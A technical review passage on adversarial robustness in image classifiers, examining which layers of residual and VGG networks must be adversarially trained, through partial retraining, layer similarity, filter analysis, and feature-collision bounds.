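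If the front of the network blocked every harmful direction, as in the repaired network A, making the later layers less sensitive wouldn't help against attacks on the image. Kumari and colleagues found that it does help. Their method, latent adversarial training, fine-tunes a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Each batch contributes two losses:

ω · L(attacked images) + (1 − ω) · L(attacked activations).

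Adversarial training can combine a loss on perturbed images, weighted by ω, with a loss on perturbed activations, weighted by 1 − ω. For the first loss, projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbs the images as usual. For the second, the clean images pass through the network up to a chosen layer, PGD perturbs the activations there, and the remaining layers classify the result. The best value of ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which gives the loss on perturbed activations 80% of the weight.

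The fine-tuning took one to five passes through the training data. The table compares it with the same amount of further adversarial training on images alone, and with a version that adds random Gaussian noise to the activations. Accuracy under attack is the percentage of images classified correctly after 100 steps of PGD on the image. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

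| Dataset | Images only | Noise in the activations | PGD in the activations | Clean accuracy, images only | Clean accuracy, PGD in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 | 87.27 | 87.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 | 60.38 | 60.94 |
| SVHN | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 | 91.88 | 91.65 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 | 91.83 | 89.86 |
| MNIST | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 | 98.40 | 98.38 |

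On CIFAR-10 the method added almost seven points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. Noise added almost nothing, so the disturbance to the activations that later layers receive has to point in a harmful direction. The strength of the search also matters, because replacing PGD with the single-step FGSM at the hidden layer gave only 48.83% on CIFAR-10.

The figures are for the best layer on each dataset, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little. But on CIFAR-10, choosing one of four layers at random at every step gave 53.50%, so the gain doesn't depend on finding the right layer. Robustness improved as the attacked layer moved deeper, until the trend reversed near the end of the network. This matches the accuracies of the separated parts, which were lowest at deep layers other than the last few.

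PGD on the image can miss attacks that AutoAttack finds. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues includes a 2019 network credited to Singh, one of Kumari's co-authors. Its clean accuracy is also exactly 87.80%, so it is probably the same network as Kumari and colleagues'. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 49.12%, about four points below the PGD figure but five points above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

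Adversarial training on images leaves room for improvement in the later layers. One reason could be that the early layers still let some harmful perturbations through, which a less sensitive second half of the network would amplify less. Another could be overfitting, for which there is separate evidence in the later layers.

### Which layers treat images alike

Cianfarani and colleagues compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same images as similar. Let X contain the activations of n images at one layer, with one row per image, and let Y contain the activations of the same images at another layer. After subtracting each column's mean,

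CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number is the cosine similarity between two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, that list the inner product of every pair of images. A value of 1 means that the tables agree up to a constant factor. Rescaling or rotating a layer's activations has no effect, and the layers can have different sizes.

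The experiments used WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on two small subsets of ImageNet, and compared clean images with attacked ones at the same layer. In the natural networks, similarity stayed high through a fraction of the early layers, up to a third of them on the ImageNet subsets, and fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In the robust networks, it fell only in about the last ten layers. Convolutions, normalisations and activation functions were counted as separate layers, so in WRN-28-10 these ten are roughly the last residual block and whatever follows it.

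CKA changes little under small perturbations, which could explain why these curves seem to conflict with those of Bakiskan and colleagues, in which the two kinds of network diverge fastest in the early layers. If an attack adds to each image's activations a component at right angles to everything else, only the diagonal of the table changes. The diagonal entries grow by 1% at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of 0.1, and by 36% at a ratio of 0.6. A perturbation can therefore grow tenfold in the early layers, from 1% to 10% of the signal, and hardly move the curve. The paper's description of the early layers as "largely unaffected" refers to how images relate to one another, and doesn't rule out growth in the perturbation.

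For the same reason, high similarity in a robust network doesn't mean that the attack has failed. The robust WRN-28-10 classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones, even though clean and attacked activations looked alike through most of the network. The differences that cause the additional errors are either too small for CKA to detect or appear only in the last block.

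Adversarial training also makes a network's layers more similar to one another. In naturally trained networks, CKA between all pairs of layers shows distinct blocks of similar neighbouring layers. In robust networks these blocks almost disappear, and even distant layers are similar. The effect grew stronger as Cianfarani and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 2/255 to 16/255, and was slightly weaker in wider networks. They suggest that robust classification uses more of a network's capacity, leaving its layers less specialised. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also found greater similarity between layers, and between clean and attacked activations, regardless of the learning scheme, so labels don't seem to cause either pattern.

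Cianfarani and colleagues found very little similarity when they directly compared natural and robust networks with the same architecture. But they infer that early layers play similar roles in both kinds of network, because the first two stages of WRN-28-10 came close to their final state within ten epochs under both natural and adversarial training. That doesn't follow, since two networks can settle quickly into different states.

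The later layers kept changing during adversarial training. After about 30 epochs, their activations moved away from their earlier values, and the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss continued to fall. By the end, the network classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly, 54 percentage points more than on test images. Latent adversarial training may work partly because it gives the later layers perturbations that they can't have memorised from attacks on the training images, but neither paper tests this explanation.

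### What the filters look like

The filters of the first convolution give the most concrete picture of how a layer can remove a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues examined a small convolutional network, not a residual one, that they had trained adversarially on MNIST. Of its 32 first-layer filters, it used only three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. With the bias and the ReLU, such a filter computes

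ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel x. It outputs zero for all sufficiently dark pixels, so small changes to them vanish.

This trick works on MNIST because most pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1), and the attacker can change each by at most 0.3. If one filter has α = 1 and β = 0.4 and another has α = 1 and β = 0.6, subtracting the second output from the first gives 0 for every pixel below 0.4 and 0.2 for every pixel above 0.6. Under attack, black pixels stay below 0.4 and white pixels stay above 0.6, so the subtraction removes the whole perturbation from both. Photographs contain every brightness in between, so the same operation would erase much of the image along with the perturbation.

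Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 robust models from RobustBench with those of the same architectures without robust training. In the first convolution, almost all the robust models had many filters that form a weighted sum of the colour channels at each pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, together with a ReLU, act as thresholds. Activation plots from a WRN-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 showed that such filters removed the perturbation from only parts of the image, such as the cat or the background.

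To measure differences by depth, they divided each filter by its largest weight, described its shape by nine coefficients, and computed how far the distributions of these coefficients diverged between robust and ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the divergence was high in the first convolution and low in the layers after it, then rose with depth and peaked in the last fifth of the network. The early peak disappeared when they included the second layer's filters with the first's, so the early change in shape is specific to the first convolution.

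In the deepest layers, most of the ordinary models' filters resembled blurs, while the robust models' filters were more varied. Ordinary models also had more filters with weights close to zero. These differences could mean that robust classification needs more complex processing at the end of the network. They could also mean that CIFAR-10 is too easy for such large networks, so ordinary training leaves many of their late filters unused.

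The comparison across datasets supports the second explanation. All accuracies are averages in percent. The robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Divergence in filter shape | 3 × 3 filters per model | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 9.1 million | 92.2 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
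| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 9.3 million | 72.7 | 62.2 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 2.0 million | 78.5 | 60.7 | 30.8 |

On ImageNet, the filters of robust and ordinary models had almost the same shapes, although the robust models classified 30.8% of attacked images correctly. The ImageNet figures exclude the first convolution, which uses larger filters in these models, so they provide no evidence about thresholds in the stem. In the rest of the network, a model can evidently become considerably more robust without new filter shapes. The measure ignores each filter's strength and how a layer combines its filters across channels, and either can determine whether a perturbation grows or cancels.

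Thresholding filters aren't sufficient for robustness either. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features of their robust MNIST network into other networks by hand, including the first-layer thresholds, then trained them without attacks. PGD fooled these networks on every test image.

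## Which layers have to be trained adversarially?

Comparing a robust network with a non-robust one shows where they differ, but not which differences are necessary for robustness. Partial retraining tests this more directly. Researchers freeze some layers of a trained network, reset the others to random weights and retrain only those. If a naturally trained network becomes robust after adversarial retraining of its first ten layers alone, the weights of the later layers didn't have to change.

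### How partial retraining works

Most experiments cut the network at one point into a front (everything before the cut) and a back (everything after it). There are two ways to combine a robust, meaning adversarially trained, front with a natural back, and two ways to combine a natural front with a robust back.

| Result | Frozen part of the original network | Part that is reset and trained again |
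|---|---|---|
| Robust front, natural back | robust front | back, on clean images |
| Robust front, natural back | natural back | front, on attacked images |
| Natural front, robust back | natural front | back, on attacked images |
| Natural front, robust back | robust back | front, on clean images |

During adversarial retraining, PGD still perturbs the image using gradients computed through the whole network, including the frozen layers. Training updates only the weights of the other layers.

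Batch normalisation needs special treatment because it stores averages as well as learned weights. Bakiskan and colleagues freeze the weights but let the averages keep updating, because attacked images give a layer's inputs a different distribution from clean ones. For example, a channel might have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but 12 and 2 on attacked ones. With the old averages, the normalised values would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so later layers would have to learn from badly scaled inputs. Updating the averages restores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. However, it also means that frozen layers aren't completely fixed, since each channel can still shift and change scale.

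Resetting layers might itself reduce robustness, however they are retrained. To check this, Bakiskan and colleagues froze the front layers of a robust network, then reset the back layers and retrained them adversarially too. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% before this procedure and between 44.8% and 48.5% after it, depending on where they split the network. Resetting therefore lowers robust accuracy by at most 3.6 points, and larger changes must come from the type of training.

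### The case for the early layers

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) applies all four variants to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two VGG networks, which have no skip connections. It divides each network into six modules, which in the ResNets are the stem, the four stages and the linear layer.

On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early modules had adversarially trained weights. Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. When Siddiqui and Breuel increased the number of adversarially trained early layers in ResNet-18 one at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. They concluded that adversarially retraining the early layers alone is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness.

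The paper's results on larger images fit this less well. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the later modules mattered more than on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, stages 2, 3 and 4 were also dominant. Leaving the first two modules out of adversarial retraining still gave poor robustness, so the early layers may be necessary on ImageNet, but they aren't sufficient. This evidence comes only from ResNet-50 and a fast form of adversarial training that uses one attack step and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

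Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects fill more of a large image, so a network has to combine information from a wider area, and that on ImageNet the first modules contain too few of the weights. The stem may be another reason. They report using identical residual architectures on all datasets. The original stem, with its max pooling, reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 before stage 1, whereas networks with the usual CIFAR-10 stem reach that size only in stage 3. "The first two modules" of Siddiqui and Breuel's networks may therefore do work that other CIFAR-10 networks spread over three stages. On a 224 × 224 photograph, the same stage 1 works at 56 × 56 and leaves much more for the later stages to do.

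Siddiqui and Breuel also retrained all 64 combinations of ResNet-18's six modules on CIFAR-10, to see whether a mixture of early and late modules might do better than a single cut. For each module, they compared the median accuracy of the combinations that included it with the median of those that didn't. Including the initial modules raised the median robust accuracy, and they infer that no special mixture is robust. The medians can't rule out such a mixture, because a few unusually good combinations would hardly affect them.

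### Each stage's share

Bakiskan and colleagues published the full numbers for CIFAR-10, so we can calculate each stage's contribution. Their residual network has four stages of two blocks. They trained it adversarially, froze the front, and retrained the back on clean images. The table shows how the results change as the frozen front grows. Loss and robust accuracy are measured under a 100-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, and the shares are fractions of the total change from the natural to the fully robust network.

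| Robust layers kept | Loss under attack | Share of the fall | Robust accuracy | Share of the rise | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.05 | | 0.00% | | 94.53% |
| Stem and stage 1 | 19.77 | 50% | 1.43% | 3% | 92.03% |
| and stage 2 | 10.74 | 25% | 12.47% | 23% | 89.51% |
| and stage 3 | 6.80 | 11% | 29.34% | 35% | 86.18% |
| and stage 4 | 2.32 | 12% | 45.05% | 32% | 84.90% |
| and the linear layer | 1.63 | 2% | 48.38% | 7% | 84.01% |

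The stem and stage 1 account for half of the improvement in loss but almost none of the improvement in accuracy, 90% of which comes from stages 2 to 4.

The stem contributes little to the first half. Keeping only its robust convolution and normalisation lowers the loss to 36.13, which accounts for about 5% of the total fall. The last convolutions in the branches of stage 1's two blocks together account for about 40%. This may be because natural training can still determine what a block adds to its skip connection as long as the last convolution of its branch is free.

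Bakiskan and colleagues prefer loss to accuracy because accuracy doesn't change when an answer improves but remains wrong. If a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 or 0.51, its accuracy on that image is zero either way, but its loss is 4.6 at 0.99 and 0.7 at 0.51. Likewise, reducing the loss from 38 to 20 roughly halves the gap between the wrong logit and the correct one, although the attack still succeeds on almost every image.

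They also note that the loss falls exponentially as the robust front grows, and infer that the first few layers play a major role. But an exponential decline removes about the same fraction of the remaining loss at each step. From the top of the table to the bottom, the loss falls by factors of 1.9, 1.8, 1.6, 2.9 and 1.4, so stage 4 has the largest proportional effect. The early layers account for the largest share of the absolute fall mainly because they come first, when the most loss remains.

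A low loss doesn't even imply a working defence. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, which is slightly lower than the 2.32 in the table for a network with 45% robust accuracy. In another of Bakiskan and colleagues' experiments, adversarially retraining only the stem of a natural network reduced the loss under attack from 38.05 to 2.38, which is 98% of the way to the robust network's value. But the retrained network had practically stopped using the image, and it classified only 15% of clean images and 9% of attacked ones correctly.

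Accuracy can also misrepresent each stage's contribution, because stages may depend on one another. If a network withstands attacks only when stages 1 and 2 are both robust, the entire gain is attributed to whichever stage is added second. The table adds stages from front to back, so the gains it lists for later stages may also depend on stage 1.

The shares also rest on one run per cut. In Bakiskan and colleagues' control runs, which froze part of a natural network and retrained the rest naturally, the loss under attack ranged from about 32 to 58, although every network was fully natural. One can correct for some of this variation by measuring, at each cut, how much of the gap between fully natural and fully adversarial retraining remains. The shares then become 58%, 26%, 3%, 12% and 2%. The first two change little, but stage 3's share falls from 11% to 3%, so the ranking of the later stages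 isn't reliable.

The pattern doesn't depend on skip connections. In a VGG network with 13 convolutions, keeping the first two robust accounted for 57% of the drop in loss but again yielded hardly any accuracy (1.8%).

### The part that is trained last

Running the same experiments in the other order changes the results so much that position alone can't explain them. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for all four variants in Bakiskan and colleagues' residual network.

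| Cut after | Robust front, natural back: back trained last | Robust front, natural back: front trained last | Natural front, robust back: back trained last | Natural front, robust back: front trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 0.00 | 9.33 | 47.11 | 13.87 |
| Stage 1 | 1.43 | 13.58 | 43.10 | 0.21 |
| Stage 2 | 12.47 | 29.83 | 17.45 | 0.00 |
| Stage 3 | 29.34 | 45.81 | did not learn | 0.05 |
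| Stage 4 | 45.05 | 49.08 | did not learn | 0.00 |

When the cut is after stage 3, both networks with a robust front have adversarially trained weights up to that point and naturally trained ones after it. Robust accuracy is 29% if the back was trained last, but 46% if the front was trained last, which is almost as high as in the fully robust network.

The two training orders differ in which part can adapt to the other. When the front is trained adversarially under a fixed natural back, it can learn which directions the back amplifies and suppress perturbations along them. Repairing only the first layer of network A, the two-number example, works the same way. In the other order, the robust front is fixed, and the naturally trained back can use any feature that still passes through it. If a faint feature helps separate the classes on clean images, the new back will amplify it, and the front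 can no longer be adjusted to suppress it.

A high result in the column where the front trains last therefore shows that this front can compensate for this back, not that the natural back is harmless in general. A short front can compensate less. When only the stem and stage 1 could change, the network classified 13.6% of attacked images correctly, but only 17.0% of clean ones.

The networks with a natural front are harder to reconcile with the claim that early layers must be trained adversarially. When Bakiskan and colleagues froze a naturally trained stem and stage 1 and trained all the later layers adversarially, robust accuracy was 43.1%, about five points below the fully robust network. So in this network, neither the stem nor stage 1 has to be trained adversarially, as long as the later layers are. Training the stem and stage 1 adversarially isn't sufficient either, since robust accuracy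 was 1.4% when the later layers were retrained naturally.

This seems to contradict Siddiqui and Breuel, who found that retraining only the later modules failed. Resolution might explain the difference, since their stem and first stage already reduce the image as far as stage 3 does in Bakiskan and colleagues' network. Retraining the later layers of that network also stops working at about that depth. Robust accuracy falls to 17.5% when stage 2 is frozen as well. When the first two convolutions of stage 3 are also frozen, the remaining layers learn nothing and accuracy stays at chance.

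Most of the damage in stage 2 comes from freezing its first block, the downsampling block, which lowers robust accuracy from 43.1% to 24.5%. About three quarters of that drop comes from freezing the convolution and normalisation on the block's skip connection, after the whole branch is already frozen. Later layers can apparently compensate for a naturally trained branch as long as the skip connection can still be trained. The exact split is uncertain because these are single runs.

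Bakiskan and colleagues think training fails in stage 3 because the perturbation has grown too large by then for the later layers to learn from the activations they receive. That fits their measurements of how the perturbation grows in a natural network. However, the training procedure may also have caused the failure. They used the same learning rate and schedule for every cut and started the later layers from random weights, which makes adversarial training hard. Gradually increasing the strength of the attack might have made some of these runs succeed. The VGG network failed even earlier, after four frozen convolutions, but they trained it with a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't show that skip connections helped.

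### Changing one layer at a time

A layer has to be trained adversarially if training it naturally is enough to ruin an otherwise robust network. Bakiskan and colleagues reset a single layer of the robust network and retrained it on clean images, with the rest of the network frozen. Retraining the stem's convolution this way lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 14.1%. The table gives the robust accuracy after retraining each of the two convolutions in each block's branch.

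| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 16.0%, 13.4% | 21.4%, 24.7% |
| Stage 2 | 15.8%, 18.5% | 26.9%, 31.3% |
| Stage 3 | 24.8%, 23.8% | 30.1%, 34.3% |
| Stage 4 | 32.6%, 34.7% | 37.1%, 39.2% |

The damage generally decreases with depth, and retraining the linear layer loses only about three points. But the damage rises again at the downsampling blocks that start stages 2 and 3, where retraining the first convolution does more damage than retraining either convolution in the preceding block.

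Replacing one layer of a robust network with a naturally trained one can overstate how much that layer needs adversarial training. A robust network with a natural stem convolution and all other layers unchanged has 14% robust accuracy, but adversarially retraining all the layers after the natural stem raises this to 47%. Accuracy was so low before retraining because the later layers had not been trained on the natural stem's output.

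The opposite experiment puts one adversarially trained layer into a naturally trained network. Robust accuracy was at most 9.7%, which is worse than guessing, so no single layer was enough to make the network robust.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one layer of a naturally trained network to its values from before training and measured clean accuracy without retraining. They call a layer ambient if the reset barely changes accuracy and critical if it destroys accuracy. The critical layers were at the beginning of fully connected and VGG networks, but in residual networks they were spread over the stages, and the pattern within each stage resembled that of a whole plain network.

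Most blocks other than the first of each stage were ambient. Resetting one of them raised a ResNet-50's error, on average, from 8.4% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. This agrees only loosely with the jumps at the downsampling blocks in the table above, because a layer that matters for clean accuracy may not matter for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also found that layers that were ambient individually were usually not ambient together. Resetting all of them at once could badly damage the network, so the results for single layers can't be added to get the result for a stage.

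Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the resets under attack. In a naturally trained ResNet-50, resetting an early layer tended to increase robust accuracy considerably without any retraining, though clean accuracy usually fell a lot. They take the increase as further evidence that the vulnerability lies in the early layers. It could equally mean that random weights in an early layer make the network respond less strongly to every detail of the image, harmful or useful.

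Zhang and colleagues tried something similar as a defence, randomly replacing some of a network's residual blocks with untrained versions for each prediction. In a network with four stages of four blocks, this raised accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack from 8.5% to 69.1%, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 0% to 5.6%.

### Small changes to a robust layer

Resetting a layer discards everything it learned. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, ask instead how much harm a small change to its weights could do. For a layer with weights W in an adversarially trained network, they define its robust criticality as

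max over ΔW of [robust loss with W + ΔW] − [robust loss with W], where ‖ΔW‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖W‖.

The robust loss is the loss on attacked images. The limit is a fraction of the layer's norm, so rescaling a layer doesn't change its score, and layers of different sizes can be compared.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was the second convolution in the last block of stage 2. Fine-tuning only this layer on clean images raised clean accuracy and preserved robustness. Zhu and colleagues then averaged the old and new weights in various proportions, and robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points when the average was close to the old weights. Fine-tuning the first convolution in the last block of stage 4 gave the worst trade-off. Across three residual architectures and three datasets, the method improved clean accuracy by around 1.5% without reducing robustness.

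Bakiskan and colleagues' single-layer experiment gives the opposite order for the same two positions. Resetting and naturally retraining the stage 2 layer left 31.3% robust accuracy, while doing the same to the stage 4 layer left 37.1%. The networks are similar enough for the reversal to be informative. A layer can tolerate small changes to its weights and still need weights that natural training would never find from a random start, while many other sets of weights can work for a layer that is sensitive to small changes. Calling a layer critical for robustness is therefore meaningful only if one specifies how far its weights may move.

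Zhu and colleagues prove that their score bounds the damage from fine-tuning, as long as the weights stay within the 10% limit. In practice, they compute the attacked images once, on the original weights, and reuse them while searching for the worst ΔW. An attacker can make new images for the changed network, so the score Zhu and colleagues compute may be too low, and the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

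### A new classifier on robust features

If the last layers of a robust network can be retrained without attacks, adapting the network to a new task could take less computation. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019). They divided the adversarially trained wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks. Starting from the output, they reset more and more blocks and retrained them on clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained only the linear layer and the last normalisation, but dropped suddenly as they included more blocks. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

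Shafahi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from robust deep features. This is consistent with the evidence for earlier layers, since all of them help produce the features that reach the linear layer. The experiment shows that the linear layer doesn't need adversarial training, but it doesn't show which earlier layers do.

Even the result for the linear layer is disputed. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining this layer from scratch on clean images can noticeably improve clean accuracy but reduces robust accuracy by more. Bakiskan and colleagues' network shows a smaller version of the same trade-off, with clean accuracy rising by 0.9 points and robust accuracy falling by 3.3. A linear layer can combine robust features in many ways, and natural training does not select for the most robust combination. Shafahi and colleagues trained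 for 20,000 steps at a low learning rate, so their classifier may not have moved as far toward a less robust combination.

Frozen features keep part of their robustness when reused for a new task. For the results in the next table, Shafahi and colleagues trained only a new linear layer on clean images from the target dataset. The attacks use 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 5/255 for the networks pretrained on ImageNet.

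| Frozen layers trained on | New linear layer trained on | Training of the frozen layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | natural | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | the same half | adversarial | 64.96% | 25.16% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | the other half | adversarial | 58.48% | 15.86% |
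| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | natural | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |

No network with natural features was robust, so a new linear layer can't supply robustness that the features lack. But the robust ImageNet features gave only 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% for a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. Results on the two halves of CIFAR-100 suggest that part of this gap comes from the new classes. Adversarially trained feature layers seem to best protect the distinctions they were trained to make, and they don't remove every harmful perturbation.

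A new task may require retraining several of the last layers, not just a new linear layer. *CARTL*, a later paper on transferring robustness, addresses this case when the retraining uses clean images. It trains the source network to keep the activations for clean and attacked images close together at the last layer that will be frozen. It then constrains the retrained layers so that they can't amplify the remaining difference.

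The last layers can also be trained on attacked images, and this takes little time when the earlier layers are already robust. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) trained networks naturally and then adversarially, and restored the natural weights in the last 4 or 12 layers. They then froze the robust earlier layers and trained the last ones adversarially for a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

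| Network and dataset | Fully robust | Last 4 layers natural | Last 12 layers natural | Last 12 after brief adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.45 | 32.12 | 16.60 | 40.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.38 | 14.65 | 1.16 | 17.90 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 41.66 | 33.85 | 28.32 | 43.29 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 20.32 | 4.68 | 0.07 | 21.50 |

With 12 natural layers, the networks recovered their full robustness after one to eight passes on average. The final figures are slightly inflated because Craig and colleagues report the best of ten trials and used accuracy on the test images to choose when to stop. The reduction in training is also smaller than it appears, because the robust front came from a network that had already been fully adversarially trained.

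The natural back did much worse on CIFAR-100, where the wide network kept almost no robustness. With 100 classes, the last layers have to separate many similar categories, so an error in how they weigh the features probably does more harm.

Craig and colleagues also offer a theorem that a robust front guarantees a robust back if each later layer depends strongly enough on the one before it. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because one of its assumptions is that each layer's output agrees with the correct class better than the previous layer's output does under every allowed perturbation. Their measurements also don't support dependence as the explanation. They estimated dependence by mutual information, which measures how much one layer's activations reveal about another's, and the natural back often scored about as high before the adversarial training as after it.

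## Is the class information lost or only misread?

Bakiskan and colleagues found that when the frozen, naturally trained layers extended into stage 3, the layers after them learned nothing from adversarial training. The frozen layers may have erased the evidence about the class, or training may have failed to find a way to read evidence that was still there. If retrained later layers classify attacked images correctly, the evidence must have survived, but if retraining fails, both explanations remain possible. Proving that the evidence was lost requires finding two images that the later layers cannot tell apart.

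### Collisions

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Let f be the front of a trained network, with its weights fixed, and let u and v be clean images from different classes. A collision occurs if an attacker can change u into ũ and v into ṽ, both within the limit, so that f(ũ) = f(ṽ). The later layers then misclassify at least one of the two. The smallest limit that allows a collision is

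ε*(u, v) = min of max(‖ũ − u‖, ‖ṽ − v‖) over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ).

If f leaves its input unchanged, the smallest perturbations that make the two images identical move each one to the midpoint between them, so ε* is half the distance between the original images. Layers can lower ε* but can't raise it above that value, because two images that are identical at the input stay identical in every later layer.

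Bhagoji and colleagues give an example in which f is a pair of ReLUs, u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). The points are about 12.04 apart, so without the ReLUs each would have to move 6.02 for them to meet. With the ReLUs, the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5). Each point has moved by 5, and the ReLUs map both to (4, 0). The attacker doesn't have to move v's second coordinate from −5 to 0, because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative number.

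Collisions between pairs limit accuracy. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of each of two classes, and 30 images of one class collide with 30 different images of the other. Any classifier built on f must get at least 30 of the 200 wrong under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 85%. If the 30 images all collide with the same image instead, the classifier can misclassify that one and get the rest right. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore record all collisions in a graph and compute the lowest possible loss from it. For each colliding pair, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the two correct classes add up to at most 1.

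The absence of collisions is weaker evidence. It means that some function of the activations classifies these images correctly under attack, but training may not find that function, and the function may fail on new images. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) computes the lowest loss any classifier could reach when the images themselves are attacked, and reports that robust training ended with a higher loss.

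### Why an injective layer counts as perfectly robust

For a linear layer and perturbations measured by their L2 length, ε* is half the length of the part of v − u that the layer doesn't erase. The singular values affect ε* only through which of them are zero, because those mark the erased directions. A layer that erases nothing and stretches a harmful direction a thousandfold therefore has the same ε* as one that copies its input.

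The two-number networks from the beginning show what this measure detects. The clean inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Layer 1 of network A copies both numbers, while layer 1 of network B outputs only 0.05x₁ + x₂.

| Collisions measured after | ε* in network A | ε* in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The measure correctly places the loss in layer 2 of network A and layer 1 of network B, which stage gain could not do.

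An injective function always gives different outputs for different inputs. An injective layer therefore cannot create a collision, so it counts as perfectly robust, however badly it arranges the information. If we replace the ReLUs in the earlier example with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, the attacked points give (4, 0) and (4, −0.05). These outputs are almost identical but not equal, so ε* returns to 6.02. In principle a later layer could magnify the difference of 0.05 and tell the images apart, though a trained network might not do this.

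Residual blocks are often injective. If the branch R has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, then

‖(x + R(x)) − (y + R(y))‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖x − y‖,

so two different inputs can't give the same sum. Without a ReLU after the addition, such a block never causes a collision. Blocks with stronger branches may or may not.

Early convolutional layers usually have far more outputs than the image has values, which leaves plenty of room to keep every image distinct. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the first convolution of a small network, before its ReLU, did not raise the lowest possible loss.

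Their fully connected networks did lose information early. These networks classify two classes of MNIST digits and have layers with 300, 200 and 2 outputs. The first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 300 numbers, which erases at least 484 directions, and the lowest possible loss jumped there. The first ReLU raised it considerably further, in both naturally and adversarially trained networks. The second linear layer added little. Adversarial training reduced the information lost at each depth, and networks with layers half or a quarter as wide lost more.

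If anything, these results understate the damage. Finding the collision that needs the smallest perturbations is hard when the network has ReLUs, and the algorithm can stop at one that needs larger perturbations. It would then miss some colliding pairs, so the true lowest loss could be higher than the reported one. A modified version of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, found far fewer collisions than this algorithm.

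Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that layers that reduce the effective dimension do the most harm. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theorems that make particular assumptions about the network's weights. These findings make the stage sizes of residual networks relevant. In the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, only the final pooling makes collisions inevitable. A ResNet-18 that keeps its ImageNet stem, however, reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 128 × 4 × 4 = 2,048 activations by the end of stage 2. It must therefore erase at least 1,024 directions by then, although these need not be directions that separate the classes.

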